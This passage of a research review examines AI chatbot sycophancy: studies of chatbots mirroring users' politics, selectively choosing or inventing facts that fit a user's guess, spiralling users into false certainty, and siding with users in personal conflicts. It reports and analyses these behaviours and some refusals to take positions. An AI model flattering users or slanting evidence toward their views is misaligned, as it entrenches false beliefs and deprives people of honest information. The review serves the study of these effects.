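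That figure depends heavily on the simulated users' own judgment. The researchers told each one to persuade the chatbot, and to end the conversation with one codeword if it succeeded and another if success seemed impossible. The main measure of agreement was therefore how often the language model playing the user signalled that it had convinced the chatbot. Sympathetic users signalled success in 68–98% of conversations, depending on their politics, and confrontational ones in 50–89%. The chatbot may have conceded less to the confrontational users, or they may have been harder to satisfy.

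Some of the positions were also compatible. One far-right position was that people have a right to question official medical claims, and one liberal position was that medical professionals and regulators should determine vaccine safety. A chatbot could agree with both users without contradicting itself, so such agreement is weaker evidence of adaptation than agreement with two claims that can't both be true.

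Bisbee and colleagues ruled out another explanation, that the simulated users had yielded to the chatbot and mistaken this for its agreement. A separate model classified most of the users as having held their positions throughout the conversations. The researchers also caution that their estimates are probably an upper limit for ordinary use, because real people express their politics less clearly and consistently than these users did.

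### Toward the user or toward the centre

John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the *Financial Times*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in 2026. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, his analysis found that the major chatbots nudge people with extreme views toward the centre. Grok steered conversations toward the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek steered them toward the centre-left. Each chatbot discussed 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, several times each with simulated users. Half of these users had no stated political background, and the other half had personas based on real Americans' beliefs. The chatbots still pulled hardliners toward the centre on average when the chatbot had information about their leanings.

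Both results can be true because they measure different things. Suppose an assistant defends a 4 on the 7-point remote-work scale when it knows nothing about the user, and a 5 when it knows the user is at 7. A test of adaptation would count that one-point shift toward the user as pandering. But the assistant is still two points more moderate than the user, so a test of where the conversation pushes people would show a pull toward the centre. That pull would disappear only if the assistant defended a 7.

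The simulated users differed too. Except for the centrists, those in *AI Pandering* were committed partisans told to win the argument, which puts more pressure on a chatbot to concede. Burn-Murdoch based his personas on survey data, and real people often hold a mixture of beliefs. His result also averages many topics, which could hide a few on which a chatbot simply mirrors its user. Neither analysis measured changes in real people's beliefs. A language model playing a hardliner may give up its position more easily than a real hardliner would, or may stick to it because it was instructed to.

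Models may not treat a user who states no background as neutral. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ. They asked each question either with no introduction or after "As a progressive Democrat" or "As a conservative Republican" and a request for the model's view. On a smaller set of questions, they also asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear.

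| What the model was told | Share of questions on which its answers were closer to Democrats' (range across six models) | How often it expected the person to want the Democratic answer (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 70–77% | 75% |
| The person is a progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| The person is a conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

By Törnberg and Schimmel's main measure, the conservative introduction moved answers about eight times as far as the progressive one. They argue that the models were already adapting to an imagined progressive when told nothing about the user. When prompted to describe who was probably asking, the models nearly always named a researcher, pollster or academic. This explanation is uncertain, because a model's description of the likely user may not match what drives its answers. But the result suggests that a centre-left lean in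 answers to users who haven't stated their politics could partly reflect a guess about who they are.

In the most recent comparison, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026), assistants differed widely in how far they adopted the user's view. The study ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. In each, the user revealed a randomly assigned political identity in small talk, asked a question, then pressed twice for a direct answer. All six adapted to the user about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so all were capable of adapting. On abortion, GPT-5.5 answered users of every kind and mirrored their views, while Google's Gemma 4 refused to take a position for anyone. Grok 4.3 accommodated conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. Claude Opus 4.8 answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else. When it did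 answer conservatives, it did not adopt their view.

On climate change and Nazism, five of the systems gave the same firm answer to every user. Grok was the exception, accommodating climate sceptics the most. It also adapted its answers about gun control to users who had only talked about abortion, so a chatbot can echo an opinion the user hasn't stated.

Timoneda also shows that averaging a system's answers across users can hide whether it echoes them. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 means that abortion should be legal in all cases, a system that tells liberals 8 and conservatives 2 averages 5. So does a system that tells everyone 5, and so does one that refuses to answer, if researchers score refusals at the midpoint. Only the first system echoes its users, but its average would make it look moderate.

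### Wording, arguments and facts

*AI Pandering* separately analyzes framing in real conversations, using WildChat, a public collection of chats with older versions of ChatGPT. Bisbee and colleagues listed 60 pairs of terms that Americans on the left and right use for the same thing, such as "undocumented worker" and "illegal immigrant". They scored the user's and ChatGPT's wording in 7,674 political conversations, from −1 for entirely liberal terms to +1 for entirely conservative ones. They excluded conversations in which the user had asked for a particular political perspective. Each one-point increase in the user's score was associated with a 0.32-point increase in ChatGPT's. When the researchers compared conversations by the same user, the figure was 0.42.

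This is good evidence that ChatGPT repeated people's words, but not that it adopted their views. Someone who asks whether illegal immigrants raise the crime rate may get a reply that uses the same phrase and explains that they don't. Repeating a term can be the clearest way to answer the question. The repetition may still help entrench beliefs, since a reply in the user's own terms gives them less reason to notice that other people describe the issue differently.

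Accepting an argument is different from accepting its conclusion. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) scored the two separately at each turn of nearly 150,000 simulated debates. They recorded the model's position on the issue and whether it challenged, qualified, accepted or amplified the user's argument. The models were more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones, even when both defended the same position. For example, both might oppose a tax increase, the left-leaning user because it burdens workers and the right-leaning user because it expands the state.

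This is compatible with Törnberg and Schimmel's finding that models adapt more to conservatives, because the two studies measured different things. Törnberg and Schimmel measured how far answers moved from a default that already leaned left, while Elbouanani and colleagues measured how readily models accepted an argument. A model's answers can move a long way for a conservative even if the model accepts more of a progressive's arguments. The models in the debates were smaller and older than today's leading assistants, and training them on different political texts could largely erase or reverse the pattern.

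Selective facts are harder to spot, because every statement in a reply can be accurate. After the conversations in *AI Pandering*, the researchers asked each chatbot whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT plainly denied it to about 60–70% of the far-right users, compared with more than 85% of the centrists and liberals. Its other replies to far-right users typically didn't endorse the claim. They acknowledged concerns or allegations before saying that investigations had found no evidence, or denied only "widespread" fraud. ChatGPT's conclusion stayed much the same, but its emphasis and apparent confidence changed. When the researchers asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, ChatGPT said no in practically every case, regardless of the user's politics.

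Recommendations varied with the user far more than factual answers did. Among authors whose politics the researchers had classified, Grok recommended conservatives to far-right users more than 90% of the time and to far-left users less than 4% of the time. ChatGPT seldom recommended conservative authors, but when it did, the user was usually conservative. A chatbot that never states an opinion could still give two users reading lists with almost nothing in common. Some of this tailoring is ordinary good service, since people ask for books they will like, and the researchers had no measure of how much would be too much.

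### When the chatbot is supposed to disagree

If assistants adapt to users by default, one possible remedy is to tell them to disagree. *Beyond One-Way Influence*, a study by Jiang, Guo and colleagues for the 2026 CHI conference on human–computer interaction, tested how well an assistant follows that instruction with real people. The researchers gave each of 266 Americans a controversial topic, such as whether high schools should require community service. Two groups debated their topics for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue against the participant's view. One group used a standard chatbot, and the other used a personalized one that was given the participant's background, some of their general opinions and their written argument on the topic. A control group read a single opposing statement and could search the web.

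The researchers confirmed that the chatbot's opening arguments took the assigned side every time. After the debate, they gave the model the conversation and asked it to rate its own position, then compared this rating with the side it had started on. The table shows the average change on a 5-point scale, ignoring direction. The three groups add up to 249 people, although the paper gives the number analysed as 259.

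| Group | People | Change in participants | Change in chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing statement only | 83 | 0.75 | None (fixed text) |
| Standard chatbot | 84 | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalized chatbot | 82 | 0.93 | 1.48 |

The average gap between participant and chatbot roughly halved, from 3.46 points to 1.71 with the standard chatbot and from 3.54 to 1.65 with the personalized one. Of the 166 debates, 133 ended with the two sides closer together without having swapped places. The chatbot moved more in 89 of these and the participant in 36. Participants who debated a chatbot didn't change their views significantly more than those who only read a statement.

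GPT-4o opposed the user at the start, as instructed, but moved toward the user's view as the user replied, which a test with a single question would have missed. Emotional appeals were among participants' most effective tactics, and about 40% of them were followed by a shift in the chatbot's position. Most shifts on both sides came early in the debate. Elbouanani and colleagues also found that models became more receptive over repeated exchanges. A likely reason is that each message adds more of the user's reasoning to the text the model responds to, while the instruction to disagree stays the same length.

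It is less clear that the chatbot was drifting toward the user in particular. Its position started an average of 3.46 points away from the participant's, out of a possible 4, so almost any shift would bring it closer to the participant. On average it ended up nearer to neutral, without changing sides. This could happen if it was adapting to the user, but also if the instruction was losing its effect and GPT-4o was returning to its usual balanced position. The researchers could have tested this by having the same chatbot defend its assigned side to people who already agreed with it. If it still drifted toward the middle, the users' opinions couldn't be the whole explanation.

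Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalization amplified the shifts on both sides, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest. The difference between the two chatbots was only 0.29 points. Given the spread of the scores, a simple comparison gives about a 10% probability that a difference at least this large would arise by chance. The difference between the two groups of participants was much smaller. Participants also rated both chatbots about equally sycophantic, at around 4.5 out of 9.

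Other research suggests that personal information matters mainly when it reveals what the user believes. Shomik Jain and colleagues at MIT studied models with access to people's earlier conversations. MIT News reports that the models mirrored users' views more only if they could accurately infer those views from the conversation. Participants said the models guessed their politics correctly about half the time, according to TUN's *Personalized AI Chatbots Risk Becoming Yes-Men*. Jiang's personalized chatbot already had the participant's opinion in writing, but the standard one would have received much the same information in the first few messages.

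The chatbot's movement doesn't show whether participants became more entrenched. If a participant stays at 5 while the chatbot goes from 1 to 3, the gap between them halves even though the participant's view hasn't changed. The participants' own scores don't show it either, because they don't record the direction of change or how certain participants were. Their certainty might have risen as they watched the chatbot give way.

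## How selectively chosen evidence can mislead a rational user

A chatbot's selective evidence can mislead users who are neither vain nor careless. Someone who weighs every fact correctly can still become sure of something false if they misjudge how the chatbot chose the facts. Several researchers have built mathematical models of users who reason perfectly. In some of these models, a sycophantic chatbot makes users certain of falsehoods, and in another it brings opposing users closer together.

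Bayes' rule is the standard account of how to revise a belief when new evidence arrives. For two competing hypotheses, A and B, it can be written as

odds of A after the evidence = odds of A before × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability of the evidence if B is true)

Suppose a user gives even odds that remote work harms young employees, and the chatbot mentions a study that the user would be three times as likely to hear about if the claim were true as if it were false. The user should then move to odds of 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. But the factor of three depends on how the chatbot found the study. If it would have produced a study like this for anyone who suspected harm, whatever the truth, the user was equally likely to hear about one either way, so the factor is 1 and the probability should stay at 0.5.

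### Examples that fit the user's guess

Confirmatory sampling means choosing examples or arguments because they fit the user's stated belief. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths analyzed how it affects a user who follows Bayes' rule. The user considers several hypotheses and tells the chatbot one of them, h*. An unbiased chatbot would ignore h* and draw its next example from the world. A sycophantic chatbot draws from p(d|h*), the distribution of examples that would occur if h* were true. The user doesn't know this and treats each example as independent evidence.

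Suppose a user is trying to guess a rule about sets of three numbers. A narrow rule allows 10 triples, and a broad rule allows 100, including those 10. The broad rule is true, but the user considers them equally likely and suggests the narrow one. The chatbot replies with one of the 10 triples that fit it. The user assumes this triple was drawn at random from those the true rule allows, which would give it a 1 in 10 chance of appearing under the narrow rule and a 1 in 100 chance under the broad one. The odds in favor of the narrow rule therefore go up by a factor of 10, and the user's belief in it rises from 0.5 to 10/11, or about 0.91. A second triple chosen the same way raises it to 100/101, or about 0.99. The user is now almost certain of a false rule, although both triples fit the true one and the arithmetic was right.

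An unbiased chatbot would draw from all 100 triples that the true rule allows. Ninety of them break the narrow rule, so a single example would refute it 90% of the time.

The user's mistake was assuming that the chatbot was choosing from all the triples the true rule allows. A user who knew that the chatbot picks triples to fit the suggestion would expect one of those 10 whichever rule was true, so they would learn nothing about the rule from seeing one.

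Suppose that half of 100 such users suggest each rule, in line with their even odds. All 50 who suggest the narrow rule get a triple that fits it. On average, so do 5 of the 50 who suggest the broad rule, because a tenth of the broad rule's triples also fit the narrow one. These 55 users now believe the narrow rule with probability 10/11. The other 45 have seen a triple that the narrow rule forbids, so they give it probability 0. The average belief in the narrow rule is therefore 55 × 10/11 ÷ 100 = 0.5, the same as before. Every user has become surer of one rule or the other, but on average they are no closer to the truth. With unbiased triples, the average belief in the narrow rule, which is false, would have fallen to 0.09.

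The same thing happens with any set of hypotheses. After an example d, a user's belief in hypothesis h is

p(h|d) = p(d|h) p(h) ÷ Σ p(d|h′) p(h′)

where the sum runs over every hypothesis h′ the user considers. To find the average belief across users, multiply this by the probability that the chatbot gives example d, then add up the results for all possible examples. If users suggest each hypothesis as often as they believe it, the chatbot gives d with probability Σ p(d|h*) p(h*). That is the same sum as the denominator, so the two cancel and leave p(d|h) p(h). Adding this up over all examples gives p(h), the belief the users started with.

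Over many rounds of unbiased examples, a user will settle on the hypothesis that best predicts the real process, which will be the truth if they are considering it. If the examples are instead drawn from h*, the user's own guess, each user settles on h* in the same way. These examples look exactly as they would if h* were true, so the user can't tell from them whether it is.

The average stays the same only because the model's users suggest hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs. Real people may instead suggest the rule they think most likely. If 100 users all gave the narrow rule a probability of 0.6 and all suggested it, one fitting triple would raise every user's probability, and therefore the average, to 0.94. Confirmatory sampling could therefore push a whole population toward an error if most people already leaned toward it.

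### The number-rule experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested their analysis with a version of a task that Wason introduced in 1960. Wason told people that the triple 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover the rule by proposing other triples. People overwhelmingly proposed triples that fitted their own guess, such as 8-10-12 for "increasing even numbers". The actual rule was "increasing numbers", so these triples fitted it too and seemed to confirm a guess that was too narrow.

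In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even, and the chatbot supplied the triples. The 557 online participants first saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. They then guessed and rated twice more, each time after a new triple from GPT-5.1. The table shows four of the five versions of the chatbot.

| How the chatbot chose triples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, first to third guess |
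|---|---|---|
| From a random list of even-number triples | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| By default, with no instructions about choosing them | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who saw random triples found the rule five times as often as those who used the default chatbot. The default group grew slightly more confident, though nearly all of them were wrong. The researchers describe the default and confirming groups as statistically equivalent, but their test allowed discovery rates to differ by up to 11.9 percentage points, twice the default group's success rate.

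Contrary to one prediction, contradicting people's guesses did not help them find the rule significantly more often than confirming their guesses did. This may be because a triple can refute one wrong guess and still fit another. The researchers' example, 2-8-14, rules out "increases by 2" but not "increasing even numbers". A random list could refute several mistaken assumptions at once.

The changes in confidence are hard to interpret because participants rated whichever rule they favoured at the time. Someone who switched from "increases by 2" to "even numbers in any order" was then rating a different belief. The fall of 56.8 points probably reflects people who gave up their first guess and had little faith in its replacement. Their doubt was mostly reasonable, since about 70% of them still hadn't found the rule. The experiment measured overconfidence well, but it was a weaker measure of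 how firmly people held on to a particular belief.

The fifth chatbot had instructions to validate participants enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but none about triples. In this group, 11.8% found the rule, twice the default rate. With around 100 people in each group, that is about 12 people instead of 6, a difference that could easily be chance. There is no sign that extra praise made people worse at the task. This fits other evidence that the selection of facts matters more than the tone, but it can't isolate the effect of tone, because the agreeable chatbot still chose its own triples and may have chosen differently from the default one.

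More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% of final confidence ratings were missing, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. This difference can't explain the main result, because the random group's average confidence would still have fallen by about 48 points even if everyone who left it had kept their original confidence.

A more serious gap is that nobody did the task without a chatbot. Wason found that people who choose their own triples tend to pick confirming ones, so the participants might have done just as badly alone. The comparison with the random group shows only that the default chatbot's examples were much less useful than an unbiased sample would have been.

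The task also differs from forming most opinions. The median participant spent 5.4 minutes on a rule they had no reason to care about. Batista and Griffiths point out that political and social beliefs may be harder to shift, but that the effect could also be stronger on those topics, because developers train models heavily to avoid giving offence. A number rule determines exactly which triples are allowed, so researchers can sample them at random. But nobody can list every fact relevant to remote work, so there is no agreed unbiased sample to compare with a chatbot's selection.

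### Conversations that spiral

The number-rule experiment gave people only two chances to react to the chatbot. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations of 100 rounds. They were responding to reports of people who became convinced of outlandish ideas after long chatbot conversations. Their simulated user starts out thinking vaccines are equally likely to be safe or unsafe. In the simulation, vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps.

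1. The user states an opinion, choosing each side as often as they currently believe it.
2. The chatbot privately draws two relevant facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing toward safety and a 40% chance of pointing toward danger.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π it gives whichever reply best supports the opinion the user has just stated, and makes the fact up if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
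4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is always impartial.

Each report changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, so the user needs 12 more reports of danger than of safety to become 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous. The researchers called this a catastrophic delusional spiral and counted how many of 10,000 simulated conversations reached it at each level of π.

With an impartial chatbot, it happens in fewer than 1% of conversations. The rate is significantly higher even when only a tenth of replies are sycophantic, and it reaches 50% when all of them are. The replies then contain no information about vaccines, and users become certain of whichever side they happened to voice early.

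The spiral comes from a feedback loop in which a user expresses a doubt, gets a fact that supports it, becomes slightly more doubtful, and is then more likely to express doubt again. To separate the loop's effect from that of false information, the researchers simulated another chatbot that invented facts at random rather than to please the user. It also misled some users, but at every value of π it misled fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did.

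Chandra and colleagues use results from SycEval to make a rough estimate of π, how often a model slants the evidence in a conversation, at 50–70% for leading models. The comparison is loose because SycEval tests factual answers. The simulation shows that slanted evidence could mislead a rational user, but not how common this is.

The first of the two remedies they then tried was restricting the chatbot to true facts. This lowered the rate, but not to the impartial chatbot's level, because the chatbot could still choose which facts to report. In the model, an impartial chatbot reports a fact that points toward danger 40% of the time. A truthful but sycophantic chatbot, talking to a user who has just expressed doubt, can report such a fact whenever at least one of its two facts points that way, which is 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). If it drew ten facts instead of two, it could do so more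 than 99% of the time. A real assistant can draw on far more than two facts about most controversial subjects, so accuracy may protect users less than the simulation suggests.

The second remedy was to tell users that the chatbot might be sycophantic, but not how often. These informed users estimated π and the truth together from its replies. They spiralled much less often, though still significantly more than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5, they spiralled less often because constant agreement is easy to detect. Users who detected it learned to ignore the chatbot and stayed unsure about vaccines.

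With both remedies in place, sycophancy still raised the rate once π reached 0.2. A truthful chatbot misled informed users more than one that made facts up did. The researchers suspect that selectively chosen facts leave fewer statistical traces for the user to notice.

However, informed users can't go wrong very often. Someone who reasons correctly and understands how the chatbot works should be wrong at most 1% of the time when they are 99% sure. If they start at even odds, at most about 1 in 99 conversations can leave them 99% confident in the falsehood, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they consider possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates still matter at scale, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

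A rational user who knows that a chatbot may choose its evidence selectively has been compared to the judge in an economic model called Bayesian persuasion. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts anyone who is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. Without further evidence, each defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty, so the judge convicts nobody. The prosecutor then orders an investigation that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows how the investigation works and correctly gives each flagged defendant a 50% chance of being guilty. The judge's belief in guilt, averaged over the 100 cases, is still 30%, but 60 cases now reach the threshold and end in conviction.

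### Users who correct for the slant

Conlon and Schwardmann found the opposite in their experiment, where ordinary chatbot advice brought people who leaned different ways closer together. They explain this with a model in which two users disagree about some quantity. The chatbot has its own estimate, *s*, but balances accuracy against pleasing the user by shifting its advice toward the user's side by an amount β. It gives *s* + β to the user who leans up and *s* − β to the user who leans down.

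Users don't know β exactly, but they know how large it is on average. They remove this expected slant from the advice, then take a weighted average of the result and their own prior view. If *w* is the weight they put on the advice, then

change in gap = *w* × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − initial gap]

For example, suppose two users start at 6 and 2 on the remote-work scale, the chatbot's honest estimate is 4, and each user weighs the corrected advice and their own view equally.

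| Actual slant | Slant users expect | Advice they receive | Final views | Gap (initially 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 and 3 | 5 and 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 and 3 | 5.5 and 2.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 and 1 | 6 and 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 7 and 1 | 6.5 and 1.5 | 5 |

In the first row, both users work out that the honest estimate is 4 and move halfway toward it. The chatbot's sycophancy doesn't change where they end up, because only slant beyond what users expect has an effect. In the third row, this extra slant completely cancels the convergence.

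Naive users, who expect no slant, converge less, and they move apart only when the slant is more than half the initial gap. Users in this model also become more certain whenever they take advice, even if it moves them toward the other side, because they treat it as informative.

### Why the models disagree

Whether users converge or spiral depends at least as much on what the chatbot's replies contain as on whether users know about the bias. Naive users can converge in Conlon and Schwardmann's model, and informed users can spiral in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, every piece of advice includes the chatbot's honest estimate, and the user only has to remove the slant. In Batista and Griffiths' model, the chatbot's example depends entirely on the user's suggestion, so it contains no honest estimate to recover, and an informed user can only ignore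 it. The chatbot simulated by Chandra and colleagues is in between, because some of its replies are impartial and the user can't tell which.

The models also differ in how easily users can correct for the bias. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, users know the bias's direction and average size, so they can subtract it. Correcting for facts that a chatbot has left out is harder, since the user has to imagine what those facts might be. A user asking about remote work who hears four arguments about lost mentoring would have to consider how many arguments for working from home the chatbot could have given instead.

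Conversation length also matters. Conlon and Schwardmann's users receive advice once, so their new opinion never influences what the chatbot tells them next, whereas in the simulation this feedback happens 100 times. Conlon and Schwardmann also measure a different outcome, the average gap between two groups, while Chandra and colleagues count individuals who become almost certain of a falsehood. As in the prosecutor's case, the number of people past a threshold can rise without any change in the average belief.

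Experiments on selective information suggest that neither fully naive nor fully sophisticated users are typical. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2017) found that some participants corrected fully for information they couldn't see, while many ignored it completely. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) describes a version of the experiment in which a participant and five computer players each had a private signal, and the participant estimated the average of all six. A simple hint to pay attention to the signals that the information source hadn't shown halved the number of people who neglected them. A similar reminder might help some chatbot users, though they wouldn't know how many facts were missing.

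Feedback also seems to help. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which players with private information tended to disclose it when it was favourable and withhold it when it wasn't. Many recipients were not suspicious enough of this silence unless they got repeated feedback. Someone who asks a chatbot to forecast a company's earnings will eventually learn whether it was right, but someone who asks whether remote work harms young employees may never find out, so they have less chance to learn how much to discount the reply. Conlon and Schwardmann's assumption is therefore more plausible for questions with checkable answers than for opinions.

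Users may also encourage slanted answers by checking only the ones that surprise them. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, model a company that wants its chatbot to seem as reliable on the user's topic as advertised. The user knows how the chatbot turns its assessments into answers, but not how reliable it is on that topic. A well-informed source relies less on prior beliefs and so gives bolder answers. A less reliable chatbot can therefore seem more reliable by exaggerating, or moving its answers further from what the user expects. Exaggerating remains the company's best policy even if the user checks every answer. But if the user checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the best policy becomes sycophantic for at least some answers, because those close to the user's view are checked less. Checking expected and surprising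 answers equally often would remove this incentive, but the company would then gain by exaggerating again.

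## Experiments with chatbots told to agree

Experiments are needed to show how slanted evidence affects real people, since mathematical models can only show how it would affect someone who reasons perfectly. The most direct method is to instruct a chatbot to agree with some participants and then compare those participants with others. This lets researchers control how agreeable the chatbot is, though it may be more one-sided than the chatbots people normally use.

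In experiments, agreeable chatbots made people's political opinions more extreme and made people in personal conflicts more convinced that they were in the right. When people used a chatbot to look up facts, instructing it to please them made no detectable difference.

### Political opinions

Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated how much they supported gun control and how certain they were, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, then gave both ratings again. As Hedrih describes, the researchers told one group's chatbot to validate and affirm the participant's view, and another's to question it and introduce other perspectives. A third group used GPT-4o without special instructions. The fourth, a control group, talked to it about owning dogs and cats.

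*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the agreeable chatbot raised attitude extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, while the disagreeable one lowered extremity by 2.28. These effects are small. The 7-point remote-work scale covers six points from end to end, so 2.68% of it is about 0.16 points. A group's average would shift that far if roughly one user in six went from 5 to 6 and nobody else moved. Extremity differed by almost 5 percentage points between users of the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots, but nearly half of that difference came from the disagreeable chatbot making people more moderate.

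In the second experiment, 1,019 people discussed abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with GPT-5. From the experiments together, the researchers concluded that agreeable chatbots made people more extreme and more certain in their views, and that disagreeable ones made them less so.

The ordinary assistant in the first experiment did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted it would. Iyer takes this to mean that GPT-4o did not behave like a sycophantic chatbot by default. That may be right, but even explicit instructions to agree produced a shift of less than 3 points, and with only about 270 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect half that size.

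People also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy after talking to the agreeable chatbot. They enjoyed these conversations more and consistently chose agreeable chatbots over disagreeable ones. They considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased.

That last result bears on whether users correct for sycophancy. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, users discount what a chatbot tells them by the slant they expect, so someone who thinks an agreeable chatbot is unbiased won't discount it at all. By the same reasoning, people should discount what a disagreeable chatbot tells them, since they consider it biased. Yet the disagreeable chatbots made people more moderate and less certain, so participants can't have dismissed them entirely.

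### Facts and validation

The agreeable chatbots in the first two experiments could both praise a view and supply evidence for it. The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested which of these mattered. It used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, left out the ordinary assistant, and split the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots into versions with and without facts.

| | With facts | Without facts |
|---|---|---|
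| Agreeable chatbot | Gives facts that support the user's view | Only validates the view |
| Disagreeable chatbot | Gives facts that challenge the view | Only disagrees |

If a user was worried about remote work, for example, the agreeable chatbot with facts might mention that junior staff get less feedback at home, while the one without facts could only say that the concern was thoughtful and that many people would understand it.

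When the chatbots gave facts, people who used the agreeable one ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who used the disagreeable one. Without facts, there was no such difference. Rathje and colleagues concluded that one-sided facts caused the effects on extremity and certainty, while validation caused the effect on enjoyment.

Persuasive arguments theory predicts this, since a chatbot should make a user's view more extreme by supplying new arguments for it, but not by merely approving of it.

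The certainty result is more surprising. Petrocelli and colleagues had found that people become surer an attitude is correct when they hear that others share it, so one might have expected approval alone to raise certainty. Perhaps people don't treat a chatbot's agreement like another person's, or they already know that chatbots tend to agree. The second explanation fits poorly with participants' belief that the agreeable chatbots were unbiased.

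The experiment is good evidence that facts matter more than validation, but weaker evidence that validation has no effect. If the five groups, including the control group, were about the same size, each had fewer than 240 people. The estimates from Brauer's experiments suggest that an effect of repetition or approval could be too small to detect in groups that size.

Comparing the two chatbots that gave no facts also can't reveal an effect they shared. Participants in both groups stated their opinions, and if putting a view into words makes it slightly more extreme, both groups could have shifted equally. Comparing each group with the people who talked about pets would reveal this.

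It is also hard to separate the effect of the facts from the effect of tone, because the agreeable chatbot presented facts supporting the user's view and the disagreeable one presented facts opposing it. An experiment could separate the two by having a friendly, approving chatbot present evidence against the user's view and a neutral one present evidence for it.

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) describes a similar experiment. Participants learned about ranked-choice voting, in which voters put candidates in order of preference, from AI search results that were either for or against it. For each side, some participants got a neutral tone and others a highly sycophantic one. Which side participants saw strongly affected their attitudes to ranked-choice voting. The sycophantic tone had a smaller but statistically significant effect of its own.

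So tone may matter after all, though less than content. But this experiment measured persuasion more than entrenchment, because the researchers assigned information at random, regardless of what participants already thought, and chose a policy that many people know little about. Participants who had already heard of ranked-choice voting were less affected by both the information and the tone. People have usually heard far more about gun control or abortion, which may partly explain why the effects in the political experiments were small.

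### How often models side with people in personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues studied a different kind of belief, about whether a person had behaved well toward someone else. They first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done. The models were GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They ran the tests between March and August 2025, so all the models are older than today's leading assistants.

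The main test used 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered, either on the discussion site Reddit or as professional advice columnists. GPT-4o classified each reply by whether it explicitly endorsed the user's action, explicitly declined to endorse it, or did neither. The researchers then calculated

endorsement rate = endorsing replies ÷ (endorsing replies + non-endorsing replies)

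The published abstract by Cheng and colleagues states that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This almost certainly means 49 percentage points, which would put the models' average at about 88%, more than twice the human rate of 39%. A relative increase of 49% would put it at only about 58%. A chart in the preprint, where the average was 47%, labels each model with its difference from the human rate. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, also reads the figure as percentage points, and reports that the highest-scoring model, one of Meta's Llama models, endorsed users' actions 94% of the time, 55 points above the human rate.

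The 88% endorsement rate covers only replies that took an explicit position on the user's action, which for the median model were 885 of 3,027. The researchers tried several other ways of counting the excluded replies and still found that models endorsed actions much more than humans did. The human rate comes from popular Reddit replies and advice columns, whose writers may be blunter than the friends a user would otherwise ask.

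A second test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, and told each model to reply with one of two verdicts. On average, the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases, about as often as a model answering at random would. Testing posts where the forum had cleared the poster would help show whether the models favored posters or were just poor at predicting the forum's verdicts.

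The third test used thousands of statements about potentially harmful actions, including deception, irresponsible behavior and self-harm. Among replies that took an explicit position, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time on average.

### What agreement does to people in a conflict

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In one, 804 participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts. The forum had judged the posters to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with them. Half the participants read a reply that took the poster's side, and the others read one that agreed with the forum.

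In another experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The agreeable version had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

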